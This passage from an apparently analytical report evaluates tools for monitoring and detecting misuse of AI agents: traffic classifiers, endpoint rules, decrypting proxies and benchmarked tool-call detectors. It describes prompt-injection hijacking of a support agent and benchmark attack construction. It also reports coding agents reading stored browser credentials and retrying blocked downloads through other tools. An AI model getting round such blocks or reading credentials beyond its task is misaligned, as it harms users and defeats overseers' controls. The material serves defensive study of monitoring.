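Masking the addresses also put the methods at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues did this so that no classifier could take a shortcut, such as learning the address of the practice shop. That is sensible in a study of traffic patterns, but a real firewall records where each connection goes. The destination may be the best evidence available of an attack like Bao and colleagues' scheduled script, which contacts a server the company has never used.

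Also, in all 416 misuse runs, somebody gave the agent a harmful job. The test has no runs in which a prompt injection turns an agent with a legitimate job against its owner, so it leaves out cases like the email to Dana, where the harmless and harmful versions produce nearly the same traffic.

Even the strong results would leave analysts with a lot of false alarms. If Deep Fingerprinting kept its recall and false positive rate at the insurance company, where ten of 10,000 daily sessions are harmful, it would catch eight or nine of them and raise about 106 false alarms a day. Precision would be roughly 7%, compared with 89% on the test set. The methods with no false alarms in testing could also raise about 160 a day, because zero false alarms in 189 sessions is consistent with a rate of 1.6%.

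For these three kinds of misuse, network tools appear to do better than the near-chance results predicted by the claim that they can't distinguish harmful sessions. That claim remains plausible for a hijacked agent whose theft follows the same steps as its normal work, which this dataset doesn't test.

### Recognising the type of work and the single step

A network tool that can't recognise malice might still be useful, because it could detect a support agent doing something other than support. Li and colleagues had the 13 methods sort runs into the five scenarios. Accuracy ranged from 0.431 to 0.727, with NetMamba the best, while always guessing the most common scenario would give 0.344. Overall, the methods labelled 35.1% of the scientific evidence runs as general questions, and 22.8% of the general questions as scientific evidence. Both tasks involve searching, reading and summarising.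 A classifier this accurate might detect a support agent that starts attacking websites, but probably wouldn't detect one that looks up the wrong customer.

Most of the useful signal was in the traffic to the model. When Li and colleagues retrained eight methods on model calls alone, average accuracy was 5.56 percentage points higher than with all traffic. Without the model calls, it was 4.31 points lower. A company that wants to know what kind of work its agents do could therefore start with the connection to the model provider. For detecting data theft, other connections may matter more because the stolen data can leave through them.

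Results for single steps were weaker. Li and colleagues divided each run into steps such as searching, fetching a page or writing code, and sorted the steps into 47 groups. Eight methods correctly labelled between 35.5% and 46.2% of the 2,101 test steps, compared with 25.1% for labelling every step "search". The ten most common groups made up 72% of the steps but at least 91% of each method's correct answers. The test set had only five exploit attempts and two attempts to bypass a restriction, too few to judge how well the methods identify these steps, which are among those a security team would most like to find.

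Even these scores depended on information that a network tool wouldn't have. The researchers used timestamps from the agent's own session log to decide where each step began. A firewall has only a stream of packets, so it would first have to estimate those boundaries.

### Identifying agents, models and team tasks

Zhang and colleagues studied GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that people build and share. They opened 50 popular ones in a browser, sent each one prompts designed to trigger its special functions, and captured the traffic. A GPT's tools run on OpenAI's servers, so the captures show only how a tool affects the timing and size of the traffic that reaches the browser, not the traffic between the GPT and its tools.

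Their classifier, AgentPrint, identified the GPT with an F1 score of 0.866. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here averaged over the 50 GPTs.) When they added traffic from 166 GPTs outside the list, the score fell only to 0.848. Without connections to other websites, such as links the browser followed from a reply, the scores were 0.824 and 0.812. The classifier also sorted captures into five kinds of behaviour, including calling an outside service, analysing a document and making an image. The F1 score for this task is 0.924 in the main text and 0.889 in the appendix.

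Zhang and colleagues made the test easier by assuming that the user talks to one agent at a time and does nothing else online, and by dropping short conversations that used no tools. On an office network, an observer would first have to separate the agent's packets from the machine's other traffic. The study shows that agents leave recognisable traffic, but it included no harmful sessions, so it does not show that misuse can also be recognised.

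Pouryousef and colleagues ran a larger set of tests, with 60,000 exchanges between a user and a model. They ran open models of about 3 to 15 billion parameters on their own server, although their paper's title refers to cloud services. They identified the model with 97.7% accuracy among ten candidates and, in a separate test, with 92.2% accuracy among 20. If the method also works on commercial services that handle many customers at once, a company could in principle use it to notice an agent that has switched to an unapproved model.

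Pouryousef and colleagues could also infer the type of prompt a user had sent, such as code generation or logical reasoning. Their abstract reports 76.7% accuracy, but the detailed results report 67.4% from the reply traffic alone, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six types. The size and timing of the request alone gave 51.7%. Prompts of one type had a median encrypted size of 1,388 bytes and those of another only 78, so a classifier could do fairly well by measuring length. They therefore prefer the reply-only result. Other laboratory datasets may contain similar accidental differences that nobody has noticed.

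Their test on teams of agents is closer to office automation. Two to five agents worked together on tasks in ten categories, including coding, contract analysis and medical reasoning. From the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model, the classifier identified the task category correctly about 86% of the time (the abstract says up to 90.7%), compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from only one agent in the team, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised. The classifier was tested on new tasks from categories it had been trained on, which is a stricter split than the one Li and colleagues used.

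Some teams had a central planner, and in others the agents talked to each other directly. A classifier scored 83% when trained and tested on the same arrangement, but 52% when tested on the other. All the agents used one small model on the researchers' machine, so the test did not measure the effect of changing the model. A company that reorganises its agents or replaces the model may have to retrain a traffic classifier, as it would a baseline of tool calls.

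### What traffic analysis reveals about people

Monitoring agents without decrypting their traffic can still reveal what a person uses them for, although Li and colleagues present it as a way to audit agents without inspecting what users write. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a person's choice of agents reveals their occupation. They ranked the agents each person used most and matched the ranking to 12 groups of occupations. For 3,306 simulated users in jobs well suited to language models, the correct group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Across all occupations, the figure was 58.9%.

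For 49 real participants, the figure was 69.1%. That result is based on the participants' preferences among agents rather than captures of their traffic, so it assumes that an observer has already identified the agents. Occupation is also a fairly mild example, and an employer already knows it. But an employee who regularly consults a medical GPT on the office network could reveal an illness to an employer who never reads the conversation.

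Canale and Soulis cite an attack by Weiss and colleagues that used the lengths of the encrypted pieces to reconstruct 27% of the replies from streaming assistants and infer the topic of 53%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the main providers have since begun to send words in batches and pad messages to standard sizes, which largely defeats this kind of reconstruction.

Protection against eavesdroppers can also weaken a company's own detector, because the detector relies on the same leaked information as the eavesdroppers. In tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, wrapping prompts in extra instructions cut the accuracy of identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. Stronger padding or deliberate delays by a provider might weaken the detector more, and the company would not control when the provider added them.

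Canale and Soulis object that a tool that infers topics comes too close to content a company shouldn't look at, and that it gives only a probability, without identifying a process or user. An employee questioned because of such a guess can't point to a message to settle the matter, because the company hasn't kept one. This objection is weaker for a server that runs only a support agent, because the traffic doesn't reflect an employee's private habits.

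### Why an independent record is still useful

A network tool can record traffic from an agent that nobody registered. A call-sequence monitor usually depends on somebody connecting the agent to it, and an employee who writes a quick script has no reason to connect it. If the script calls a model provider through the company's network, the connection still appears in the network log.

Recognising it as an agent is harder. Canale and Soulis note that discovery tools match traffic against a catalogue and can miss whatever isn't in it. Microsoft's product lists more than 31,000 applications, but an agent can reach a model through a relay with an unfamiliar name. An approved application and an unapproved script look alike in the network record if they call the same provider. The company's network may record nothing from laptops away from the office or from models that run on the employee's own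 machine. A server with a fixed job is easier to watch. The insurance company knows that its support agent needs three destinations, so it can question a fourth without consulting a catalogue.

The network record also doesn't depend on the agent's own log. Schiffer, a security architect at Akamai, which sells tools of this kind, argues that application logs record what an agent meant to do, while network records show the connections it actually made. His opinion piece contains no test data. His only evidence is his report that six agents on a computer in his home office tried to reach outside resources unless he kept adjusting them.

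The argument is still sound, although agent logs can be better than he suggests, since many record completed calls and their results. But the agent's own software writes these logs, so they can miss activity such as the scheduled script, and an attacker who controls the software can falsify them. Records on a separate device are harder for the agent to alter. Schiffer calls such records "unalterable", but an intruder with access to that device could change them too.

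The two records are most useful together. If the insurance company's agent log lists a database query and an email, but the network log shows a third connection to an unknown server, the company can tell without a classifier that the agent's log is incomplete. After an incident, the network log can also help establish which systems the agent contacted, a use Schiffer recommends. Neither comparison would catch the email to Dana, because that session uses only the expected connections and the agent logs every call.

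### Decrypting traffic at a proxy

A company can avoid much of this guesswork by decrypting the traffic at a proxy. This requires installing the company's own certificate on the agent's machine so that the agent's program accepts the proxy in place of the real server.

The gain is largest on the connection to the model. A program typically sends the task, the earlier calls and their results with each new request, so a proxy on that connection can recover most of a session without the agent's log. For the 02:14 session, the proxy could read the ticket, Ms Reed's record and the email, so it could run the same checks as a call-sequence monitor that reads content. Those checks would leave the same doubt about whether Dana is entitled to the summary. The company would still have to work out which requests belong to the same session.

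Decryption creates its own risks. The proxy handles customer records, passwords and API keys in readable form, which makes it a valuable target. If it fails, every agent behind it may stop working. Some programs reject the proxy's certificate because they accept only one specified in advance, so the company has to exempt them from decryption or do without them. Inspection also takes computing power and adds some delay, though probably little compared with the time a model needs to answer.

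A proxy also misses agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud and calls to local MCP servers. Software on the agent's machine can catch the local calls by reading text before encryption, as some research prototypes do.

The effect on privacy depends on where the company decrypts traffic. ExtraHop's manager recommends decrypting all AI-related traffic, which on employees' laptops would include private questions about health, money or a dispute with a manager. The insurance company could start with the server that runs its support agent. The company already holds the customer data on that server, no employee browses from it, and one certificate would cover the agent. This would leave out the laptops, where employees are more likely to run unregistered agents. For those, the company may have to rely on connection records or look for evidence on the machines themselves.

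## Endpoint tools tested on agents and observed in use

An endpoint tool on an employee's laptop could detect that an agent is running and raise an alarm when an agent does harm, but it may do one well and the other poorly. It might identify Claude Code on a developer's machine but fail to detect that a hidden prompt has taken control of it, or it might block a theft without recording that an agent attempted it. Researchers have tested how well endpoint tools find agents, but most of the evidence on how well the tools detect harm comes from security vendors' reports about their customers' machines.

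### Unapproved agents and their behavioural twins

Employees often don't disclose that they use AI tools. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. They also cite a finding by Snyk, a software security vendor, that about half the developers in a sample of nearly 10,000 environments had at least one MCP server on their machines. The survey covers chatbots as well as agents, so it doesn't show how many unapproved agents there are.

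An inventory of installed programs can find commercial agents but misses home-made scripts, because a script running under Python appears in the process list only as Python. A rule could instead look for typical agent behaviour by flagging any program that keeps a connection open to a model and runs commands between replies.

Canale and Soulis argue that such a rule can't work by itself. They divide what an endpoint tool can record about a program *p* into two parts,

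*x*(*p*) = (*β*(*p*), *ι*(*p*)).

The first part, *β*(*p*), is the program's behaviour: which processes started which, whether they are shells or script interpreters, and the number, timing and volume of their connections. The second, *ι*(*p*), is its identity: the names of the software, its publisher and the remote services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if *β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) but *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*). A detector *f* that uses only behaviour must give both the same result, *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* isn't, the detector either misses the agent or falsely flags its twin.

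For example, a script might contact a model's API every few seconds and pass commands to a shell. If its author replaces the model's address with that of a public software library, it becomes an ordinary automation script with the same processes and connections.

As with the semantic gap, the practical effect depends on how common the look-alikes are. Canale and Soulis accept that richer behavioural evidence, such as the rhythm of a model's streamed reply or the delay before the agent's next command, might separate real agents from real automation. The laboratory results on bursts in encrypted traffic suggest this is worth trying.

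### Agent Detector on the test bench

Their own program, Agent Detector, also tries to identify the remote service for each process with an open connection. It is an open-source Windows tool that runs once an hour and reads information Windows already keeps. A few providers, including Anthropic, publish address ranges reserved for their API, so the address alone identifies the service. Others share their addresses with unrelated websites. For those, Agent Detector checks the DNS cache, where Windows briefly keeps the addresses of names it has recently looked up, to see whether a known AI service's name resolved to that address.

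Agent Detector's catalogue has 184 entries for AI services, as well as signatures for 39 tools. It reports a probable agent when a process connected to one of these services also has a shell or interpreter among its children or grandchildren. It doesn't read prompts or block anything. When it finds an unapproved tool, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge.

Canale and Soulis compared it with three simpler detectors on one Windows 11 laptop. The first matched program names against the catalogue. The second flagged any interpreter that had both a connection to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and a shell among its child or grandchild processes. The third applied the same test to every process.

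The bench had 12 synthetic agents, nine benign workloads and three AI components that aren't agents by themselves, such as an MCP server running alone. The synthetic agents did no real work. Most contacted an AI service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell each time. Three of the benign workloads, called twins, ran the agents' scripts against services unrelated to AI. The researchers ran the bench five times, and in the table a program counts as flagged if a detector flagged it in most runs.

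| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | Twins flagged (of 3) | Other benign workloads flagged (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter with a connection and a shell | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Any process with a connection and a shell | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The result for the twins was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers built them to differ from the agents only in their destination. The results for ordinary programs are more informative. Both behavioural rules flagged `npm install`, a command that developers often use to download packages. On the laptop itself, the broader rule also flagged the VS Code editor and the Windows desktop. A software company that used these rules would get frequent false alarms. A server that runs only a support agent has few such programs, so a behavioural rule might work well there.

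Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it performs. It caught two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, and when Canale and Soulis repeated the bench with administrator rights, it caught 11. They had also changed two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same bench, so the cases that prompted those changes are no longer a fair test. Nine benign workloads are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of such programs would still flag none of the nine about one time in 13. Canale and Soulis say that the bench is too small to rank detectors and shows only where each one fails.

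### Agents that a scan misses

Agent Detector missed an agent that used a relay, a server that forwards requests to a model provider under another name, when the script contained the relay's address. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds and exited before the scan. It also missed one inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine within Windows, because the Windows process list doesn't include what runs there. The two behavioural rules flagged the relay agent, but they would also flag its twin.

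The DNS cache was another weakness. In a separate experiment, synthetic agents kept a connection open to one of four AI services with shared addresses, and Agent Detector scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. Over three repetitions, it identified the service in 168 of 288 scans, and never later than 295 seconds after the start. OpenAI's DNS cache entries last no more than 60 seconds. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that opens one connection and keeps it for an hour. Agents that connect only now and then are also hard to detect, even when the service has its own address range. Agent Detector reported one such agent in 15 of 40 scans at random moments.

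Most of these misses come from scanning at intervals, which many endpoint tools don't do. A tool that records events continuously can log every name lookup together with the process that made it. It could flag a process that looks up an AI service and later starts a shell. Canale and Soulis suggest this approach but did not test it. Such a tool would probably catch the five-second agent, and the expiry of DNS entries would no longer matter. It wouldn't help with an unknown relay, and the company would need a second tool inside the virtual machine.

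Commercial products also rely on identity. Defender, Microsoft's endpoint tool, has a preview feature that discovers agents on employees' machines. Microsoft's list of supported agents includes named products such as Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Desktop, but has no entry for home-made scripts. Microsoft says the feature counts each combination of user, device and agent type once.

Techzine reports that the security company CrowdStrike detects more than 1,800 AI applications on its customers' devices, with nearly 160 million installations in total. Some of those applications may not be agents, and one laptop can hold several, so the installation total isn't a count of machines that run agents.

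### Coding agents that set off alarms

Endpoint tools detect harm using rules about techniques that attackers favour, such as reading saved passwords or starting a program in an unusual way. *When AI agents look like attackers*, from the endpoint protection vendor Sophos, describes what happens when coding agents use the same techniques. Sophos examined seven days of data from June 2026 and selected the rule hits on Windows machines caused by AI agents or by programs the agents had started. The percentages are based on numbers of machines, so an agent that retries a command 50 times on one laptop doesn't distort them.

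Some of the rules block an action, while others are silent and only record it. Credential access (attempts to reach stored passwords and similar secrets) made up 56.2% of the blocking hits, and execution (suspicious ways of running code) made up 28.8%. Among the silent hits, evasion accounted for 38.5%, command and control (contact with a remote server of the kind attackers use to direct a machine) for 34.0%, and execution for 11.1%. Sophos attributes the silent hits to network calls, child processes and command lines that resemble attackers' methods.

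One rule produced 42.6% of the blocking hits for credential access. It fires when a process asks Windows to decrypt a browser's saved login data. In Sophos's example, Claude Code was using GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents. GStack's `/browse` command, which lets an agent operate a browser, started a chain of helper programs. The last was PowerShell, a Windows command shell, which asked Windows to decrypt the browser's data. A password thief could make the same request. Sophos considers the case almost certainly harmless but thinks it was right for the rule to fire.

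In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download a Python installer from python.org with `certutil`, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads, and a rule blocked the attempt. One second later, the agent tried again with a different output path. About ten minutes after that, it made several more attempts and then switched to `bitsadmin`, another Windows tool that attackers misuse, which a different rule blocked. Sophos points out that changing methods after a block used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple script, and that harmless agents now do it routinely.

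Other cases are less clear. Claude Code, running in a mode that skips requests for the user's permission, shut down a user's browser, ran a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials, and separately listed the entries in Windows' credential store. Sophos says this would be enough to get an analyst on a call, but leaves open whether it was malicious. Cursor, another coding tool, tried to write a script into the folder of programs that start with Windows. Sophos didn't have the script's contents and couldn't establish its purpose.

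### Limits of the telemetry

Sophos doesn't report how many machines ran agents, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from its data. It also doesn't compare the results with those for developers who work without agents, who may set off some of the same rules.

The sample may be very small. Four rules produced all the blocking hits for credential access, with shares of 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%. Counts of 20, 17, 6 and 4 machines, 47 in total, would give those percentages, though larger samples could too. If the true counts are close to these, a few GStack users could account for much of the largest share.

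Nobody has verified which sessions were harmful, either. Sophos inferred from context that the browser automation was harmless, which is reasonable in that case, but it didn't check with the user. The data also include only sessions that set off a rule, so they can't be used to calculate recall, the share of harmful sessions that the rules catch. The rules would miss the email to Dana, since the support agent starts no shell and opens no credential store. Sophos also has a commercial interest in showing that its rules work and that agents create new problems for defenders. The Hacker News (2026) calls the data "a narrow window on one vendor's fleet", and Sophos itself presents them as a first pass.

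The examples still support part of the claim about endpoint tools, because one clear case is enough to show that endpoint rules can fire on an agent doing harmless work. Supporting the rest would require data on how often this happens and how many attacks the same rules catch.

### Evidence from other vendors and from Uber

Elastic, another seller of endpoint security, reconstructed a Claude Code session that ran on a Mac on 23 July 2026. Shells started by the agent logged in to a web address at a free tunnelling service, with the user name and password in the command line, and fetched spending figures. The session then opened a second tunnel, which made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed background jobs to keep the connection alive after a restart.

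An intruder might do all of this to keep access to a machine, and a developer might do it to reach a dashboard on the laptop from elsewhere. Elastic concludes that its evidence fits both explanations. A monitor with access to the user's request would have an advantage here, because a request for a permanent public link to the dashboard would make the harmless explanation much more likely.

CrowdStrike says detection leads that agents trigger, meaning signs that its threat hunters consider worth following up, are "tracking at 2.5 times the rate" of those that people trigger. This sounds like a comparison of rates, but Forkast describes the figure as growth between July 2025 and June 2026. If agents' leads rose from 10 to 35 while people's rose from 1,000 to 2,000, agents' leads would have grown 2.5 times as fast but would still be less than 2% of the total. A lead isn't a confirmed attack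 under either reading.

Unlike the vendors' data, Uber's include human judgments of whether the alerts were correct. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors agents on the company's MacBooks and sends suspicious sessions to analysts. The analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be true and 49% to be false. The other 17% were correct detections of activity that wasn't malicious, mostly by Uber's own security testers. These results show that about half the alerts can be false even when a monitor has the user's request. They don't measure the accuracy of rules like Sophos's, because Uber's software reads prompts and tool calls from files that the agents keep on the laptop.

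### Whether rules should ignore who is acting

Sophos recommends adjusting some rules for known agents but keeping others in force for everyone, because the activity is risky whoever does it. Prompt injection is a good reason to follow this advice. If a company exempts everything Claude Code starts from the rule on browser passwords, an attacker who takes control of Claude Code gets the exemption too, because the program's name doesn't show whose instructions it is following.

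Keeping the rule also stops legitimate browser automation. A company can reduce this disruption by giving the agent a separate browser profile with no saved passwords. Blocking a download from python.org is harder to justify, because the employee could fetch the same file in a browser.

The Hacker News suggests narrowing execution rules by parent process, the agent's working folder or the download site's reputation, while keeping credential rules strict. Exempting reputable sites such as python.org is safer than exempting an agent such as Codex by its parent process or working folder, because these stay the same when an agent is hijacked. A download from an attacker's new server would still trigger a rule that exempts only reputable sites.

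Credential rules also need a few exceptions. Elastic notes that Claude Code reads its own login token from the Mac's password store, as documented. Blocking every such read would interfere with the agent's normal login. An exception could cover that one entry and leave the rest of the store protected. Applying some rules to everyone is a sound default, provided that each exception is for a particular action rather than a particular agent.

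A rule published by Elastic (2026) in February rates an endpoint alert as critical if the process behind it, or that process's direct parent, is a known AI tool. The Sophos examples suggest that such alerts are often harmless on developers' machines, so a company with many coding agents might find its most urgent queue full of browser automation. Elastic's July article is more selective, treating the many ordinary processes that agents start as background until credentials, tunnels or attempts to survive a restart appear.

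### Endpoint tools that read the agent's own data

Some vendors are adding the missing context to their endpoint tools. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, describes a Defender feature that blocks malicious activity while the agent is running. It relies on hooks, points where the agent's software passes data to an outside program before or after a step. For example, a hook can send Defender the result of a tool call before the model reads it, so Defender can check the text for hidden instructions.

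Microsoft lists two supported agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, calls the range of protected agents narrow but important. The feature works only where the agent's maker provides hooks, so it does not protect a home-made script.

A product that reads tool results in this way runs on the endpoint, but it is no longer only an endpoint tool as defined here. It has some of the same evidence as a call-sequence monitor. Process records can't settle a case like Elastic's, but a company may be able to connect the agent's data to its existing endpoint product instead of replacing it.

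### Agents hosted in the cloud

An endpoint tool works only on machines where a company can install it, such as laptops, the company's own servers and virtual servers that it rents and controls. The company usually can't install one on the machines where a provider runs a hosted agent. GitHub's cloud coding agent, for example, edits files and runs tests in an environment that GitHub operates. A tool on the developer's laptop may record a browser's connection to GitHub and, later, a download of the finished code, but it won't record the shells the agent starts, the files it changes or the connections it makes in between.

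If a hosted agent copied a secret or deleted a file in that environment, none of the rules Sophos describes would fire, because no matching event would occur on the laptop. The provider or the business systems the agent called may have a record of the action. However, they may not log the arguments and results, or may not let the customer read them.

Microsoft lists hosted agents using information from the platforms that host them. Microsoft says Defender's inventory covers agents built with its own Copilot Studio and Foundry, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, once the customer enables the necessary features. The Microsoft portal shows these agents in a separate tab from those found on endpoints. The inventory shows which hosted agents a company has and how they are configured, but it doesn't record what each one did in a session.

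The device does not give a complete view of hosted agents, or even of many local agents, whose model runs on a provider's servers and sends only its replies to the device. CrowdStrike therefore goes too far when it argues, according to SiliconANGLE, that the device is the one place with a complete view of an agent's actions because the agent reasons, plans and runs code there. CrowdStrike's own *AIDR* treats endpoints, cloud systems and SaaS (software that a provider runs and customers use over the internet) as three separate areas to protect.

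The insurance company's support agent runs on the company's own server, so an endpoint tool there could at least report an unexpected shell. If the company moved the agent to a provider's platform, it would lose that protection. It could still log the email to Dana at its MCP gateway and mail service, as long as the hosted agent still sent its calls through them.

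## Benchmark tests of detectors that read tool calls

Researchers test call-sequence monitors on benchmarks made up of recorded sessions, each labeled harmless or attacked. One recent detector scores very well on one benchmark and much less well on another. Interpreting either score for the insurance company requires knowing how researchers built the attacks and how rare real attacks are.

### From a session to a score

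The detector that Zavrak published in May 2026 turns each session into a graph whose nodes are tool calls. One kind of edge joins each call to the next. Another represents data flow, joining two calls when text from the earlier call's reply reappears in the later call's arguments. The detector looks for the reply's first 50 characters, or for any of its first five words that is longer than four characters. For example, if `get_policy` returns a reply that starts with a long policy number and `issue_refund` uses that number, the detector links the two calls.

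Next, a sentence encoder, which is a small language model, converts the text into numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each call gets 384 numbers for its arguments and 384 for its reply. The encoder reads only the first 512 characters, so an instruction hidden further down a long web page has no effect on the numbers. A classifier then learns from labelled sessions to score new ones.

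Zavrak tried several classifiers. Graph networks combine each call's numbers with those of the calls it is linked to, then classify the session. The other classifiers ignore the links and use only the average and maximum of each number across the session's calls. One of these, XGBoost, builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. For comparison, Zavrak also trained graph networks on metadata alone: the tool's name, the length of the reply and a hash of the arguments (a number that is the same for identical arguments but otherwise arbitrary).

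The main test used *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025), a benchmark built from 80 tasks, such as checking a calendar or searching a database. The attacks replace a call's arguments, its reply or both. For example, one task asks whether the user has any events in a particular hour, so an attack could change the hour in the request or the events in the reply. Fu and colleagues wrote 58 groups of attack templates for 29 tools and combined them across the calls in each task to produce 3,802 attacks. Zavrak used 3,797 attacked sessions and 605 harmless ones.

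| Input | Classifier | Uses links between calls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | GraphSAGE, a graph network | Yes | 0.640 |
| Content | GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.917 |
| Content | Multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network | No | 0.896 |
| Content | Logistic regression | No | 0.917 |
| Content | Random forest | No | 0.974 |
| Content | XGBoost | No | 0.975 |

Content made far more difference than the choice of graph network. This is to be expected, because the attacks rewrite text and mostly don't change which tools the agent calls. The metadata score is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.106 across three repetitions, so a single repetition could easily score near 0.5 or 0.75.

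Zavrak's metadata include tool names, which encryption hides from a firewall, but leave out timing and destinations, which a firewall can record. The 0.640 therefore doesn't measure what a network tool could achieve. Among existing records, the metadata most closely match a central log that keeps tool names and sizes but no text. Such a log seems to be a poor basis for detecting attacks like these.

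### Testing on tasks the classifier has not met

Zavrak put 70% of the tasks in the training set, 10% in a tuning set and 20% in the test set. No task appeared in more than one set, which is called task-disjoint testing. Many studies instead divide the sessions at random, so the classifier may be trained and tested on different attempts at the same task. When Zavrak divided the sessions this way, one graph network's metadata score rose from 0.640 to 0.898 and its content score rose from 0.891 to 0.992.

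The way Fu and colleagues generated their attacks suggests why recognising the task helps so much. If a task uses *n* different tools, an attack can alter or leave alone each tool's input and each tool's output, and it must alter at least one of them. The largest possible number of attacks is therefore

2²ⁿ − 1.

That gives 3 attack sessions for a task with one tool and 255 for a task with four. But each task has only about eight harmless sessions, one for each model that attempted it. A classifier that recognises a four-tool task from its tool names could label every session of that task an attack and be right up to 97% of the time, without learning anything about attacks.

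*ANT* also used a random split in its tests on encrypted traffic. Zavrak's result shows that a random split can inflate scores by a large amount, but it can't be used to work out how much it inflated the scores in *ANT*.

Keeping training and test tasks separate doesn't remove every shortcut. Fu and colleagues reused the same attack text for a given tool across tasks, so the malicious text in a test session may also have appeared in training, in a different task. Sessions with more tools are also more likely to be attacks, even in tasks left out of training, so the classifier may detect some attacks by the number of calls. Zavrak didn't test either possibility. A stricter test would keep some attack texts out of training entirely.

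A further weakness, which Zavrak acknowledges, is that eight models produced the harmless sessions but a single older model, GLM-4-Flash, produced all the attacked ones. A classifier might partly learn to recognise GLM-4-Flash's way of writing. Zavrak found that metadata couldn't identify the model, but content might. For all these reasons, 0.975 probably overestimates how well the detector would recognise a differently worded attack on another agent.

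### Attacks the detector misses

Zavrak's scores were much lower on ATBench, a collection of 999 usable sessions, about half of them attacked, with 2,084 different tools. The attacks include prompt injections, malicious tools and jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model past its safety training. The best classifier, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.784. It caught 61% of the attacks and flagged 21% of the harmless sessions. XGBoost, which did best on RAS-Eval, had an AUROC of 0.758.

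Zavrak attributes the drop to short sessions, typically of two or three calls, and to subtler attacks. The variety of tools may also matter. With about 700 training sessions and 2,084 tools, most tools can appear in the training data only a few times, if at all. An insurance company's support agent uses far fewer tools, so ATBench may underestimate how well the classifier would work on that agent, and it is a better guide to performance on a general assistant.

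Zavrak also combined the two benchmarks with harmless sessions from another source, and XGBoost reached 0.986. As Zavrak points out, the added source contained no attacks, so a classifier could improve its score by learning to recognise where a session came from. The result therefore doesn't show that more varied data make a better detector.

Results on RAS-Eval varied with the part of the call that the attack changed. In one repetition, GraphSAGE caught 87% of attacks that altered both arguments and replies, 82% of those that altered only replies, and 37% (21 of 57) of those that altered only arguments. Replacing one file name with another changes the encoder's output only slightly, by about as much as legitimate sessions differ from each other.

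The email to Dana depends on a change of this kind. A sentence encoder represents different email addresses in much the same way, so it could easily miss a mismatch that a simple comparison with the address on file would catch. The monitor must therefore compare the right fields as well as read the content.

The detector works only on finished sessions because it needs the whole graph to produce a score. Zavrak intends it for audits and investigations. At the insurance company, it could help find customers whose data had leaked overnight, but it wouldn't stop the leak.

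The graph network also needs labelled examples of attacks. In a separate test on RAS-Eval, a graph network trained on a tenth of the labels reached an AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.944 when trained on all of them. A tenth is roughly 350 sessions, of which about 300 would be attacks, and few companies have that many labelled attacks on their own agents. Zavrak tried to reduce this need by first training the network on unlabelled harmless sessions, but with 5% or more of the labels this did no better than ordinary training.

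### Whether order matters

On RAS-Eval, most of the signal was in the text of the calls. If a monitor's advantage came from the sequence of calls, a classifier that ignored the links between them should do clearly worse. The multilayer perceptron, which ignores the links, scored 0.896. The three graph networks, which use them, scored between 0.891 and 0.917, a difference of about the same size as the variation between repetitions. Logistic regression, a simple classifier that also ignores the links, matched the best graph network.

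This result provides little evidence about attacks that depend on the order of calls. Fu and colleagues' attacks change what a call contains, so the evidence is always in the content. Many of their tasks also need only one to three tools, and a session with one call has no order to analyze.

Zavrak's graphs also omit most information about the order of calls. Their edges have no direction, so they show that two calls were neighbours but not which came first. Leaving data-flow edges aside, a session in which the agent authenticates a customer, opens the record and sends an email would produce the same graph if the agent did these things in reverse order. Under many business rules, the order determines whether the session was allowed. A more direct test of order would give the same classifier each session with its calls in the original order and again in a random order, using features that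 record each call's position.

The order of calls could help detect the refund that follows a change of bank details. The text of each call may be ordinary, and averaging the numbers that represent the calls discards the order that makes the refund a violation.

### Templates of normal work

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built around such sequences. Like detectors that use windows of system calls, it learns from normal sessions and needs no examples of attacks. It uses only the order of the calls and their inputs and outputs, all of which a gateway can record.

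TraceAegis first arranges the agent's tools in levels so that, in a normal session, the agent may stay on a level or move down to the next, but never back up. Tools that the agent uses in either order share a level. TraceAegis then splits every session into short paths with one tool from each level, and a language model writes rules summarising the conditions under which each path normally occurs. For a hospital triage agent, one rule might connect knee or arm pain with a referral to orthopaedics.

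A new session has to pass two checks. If it contains a path that never occurred in training, TraceAegis flags it. Otherwise a language model compares its content with the conditions for each path. (Zavrak's comparison of earlier detectors lists TraceAegis as working without a language model at this stage, but its published prompts include one for this check.)

The refund example shows how this differs from a sliding window. In the two training sessions, the agent reads the customer's record both before and after it changes the bank details, so `get_customer` and `update_bank` share the first level. `get_policy` takes the second, and `issue_refund` and `send_email` share the third. Training produces three paths:

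- `get_customer`, `get_policy`, `send_email`
- `update_bank`, `get_policy`, `send_email`
- `get_customer`, `get_policy`, `issue_refund`

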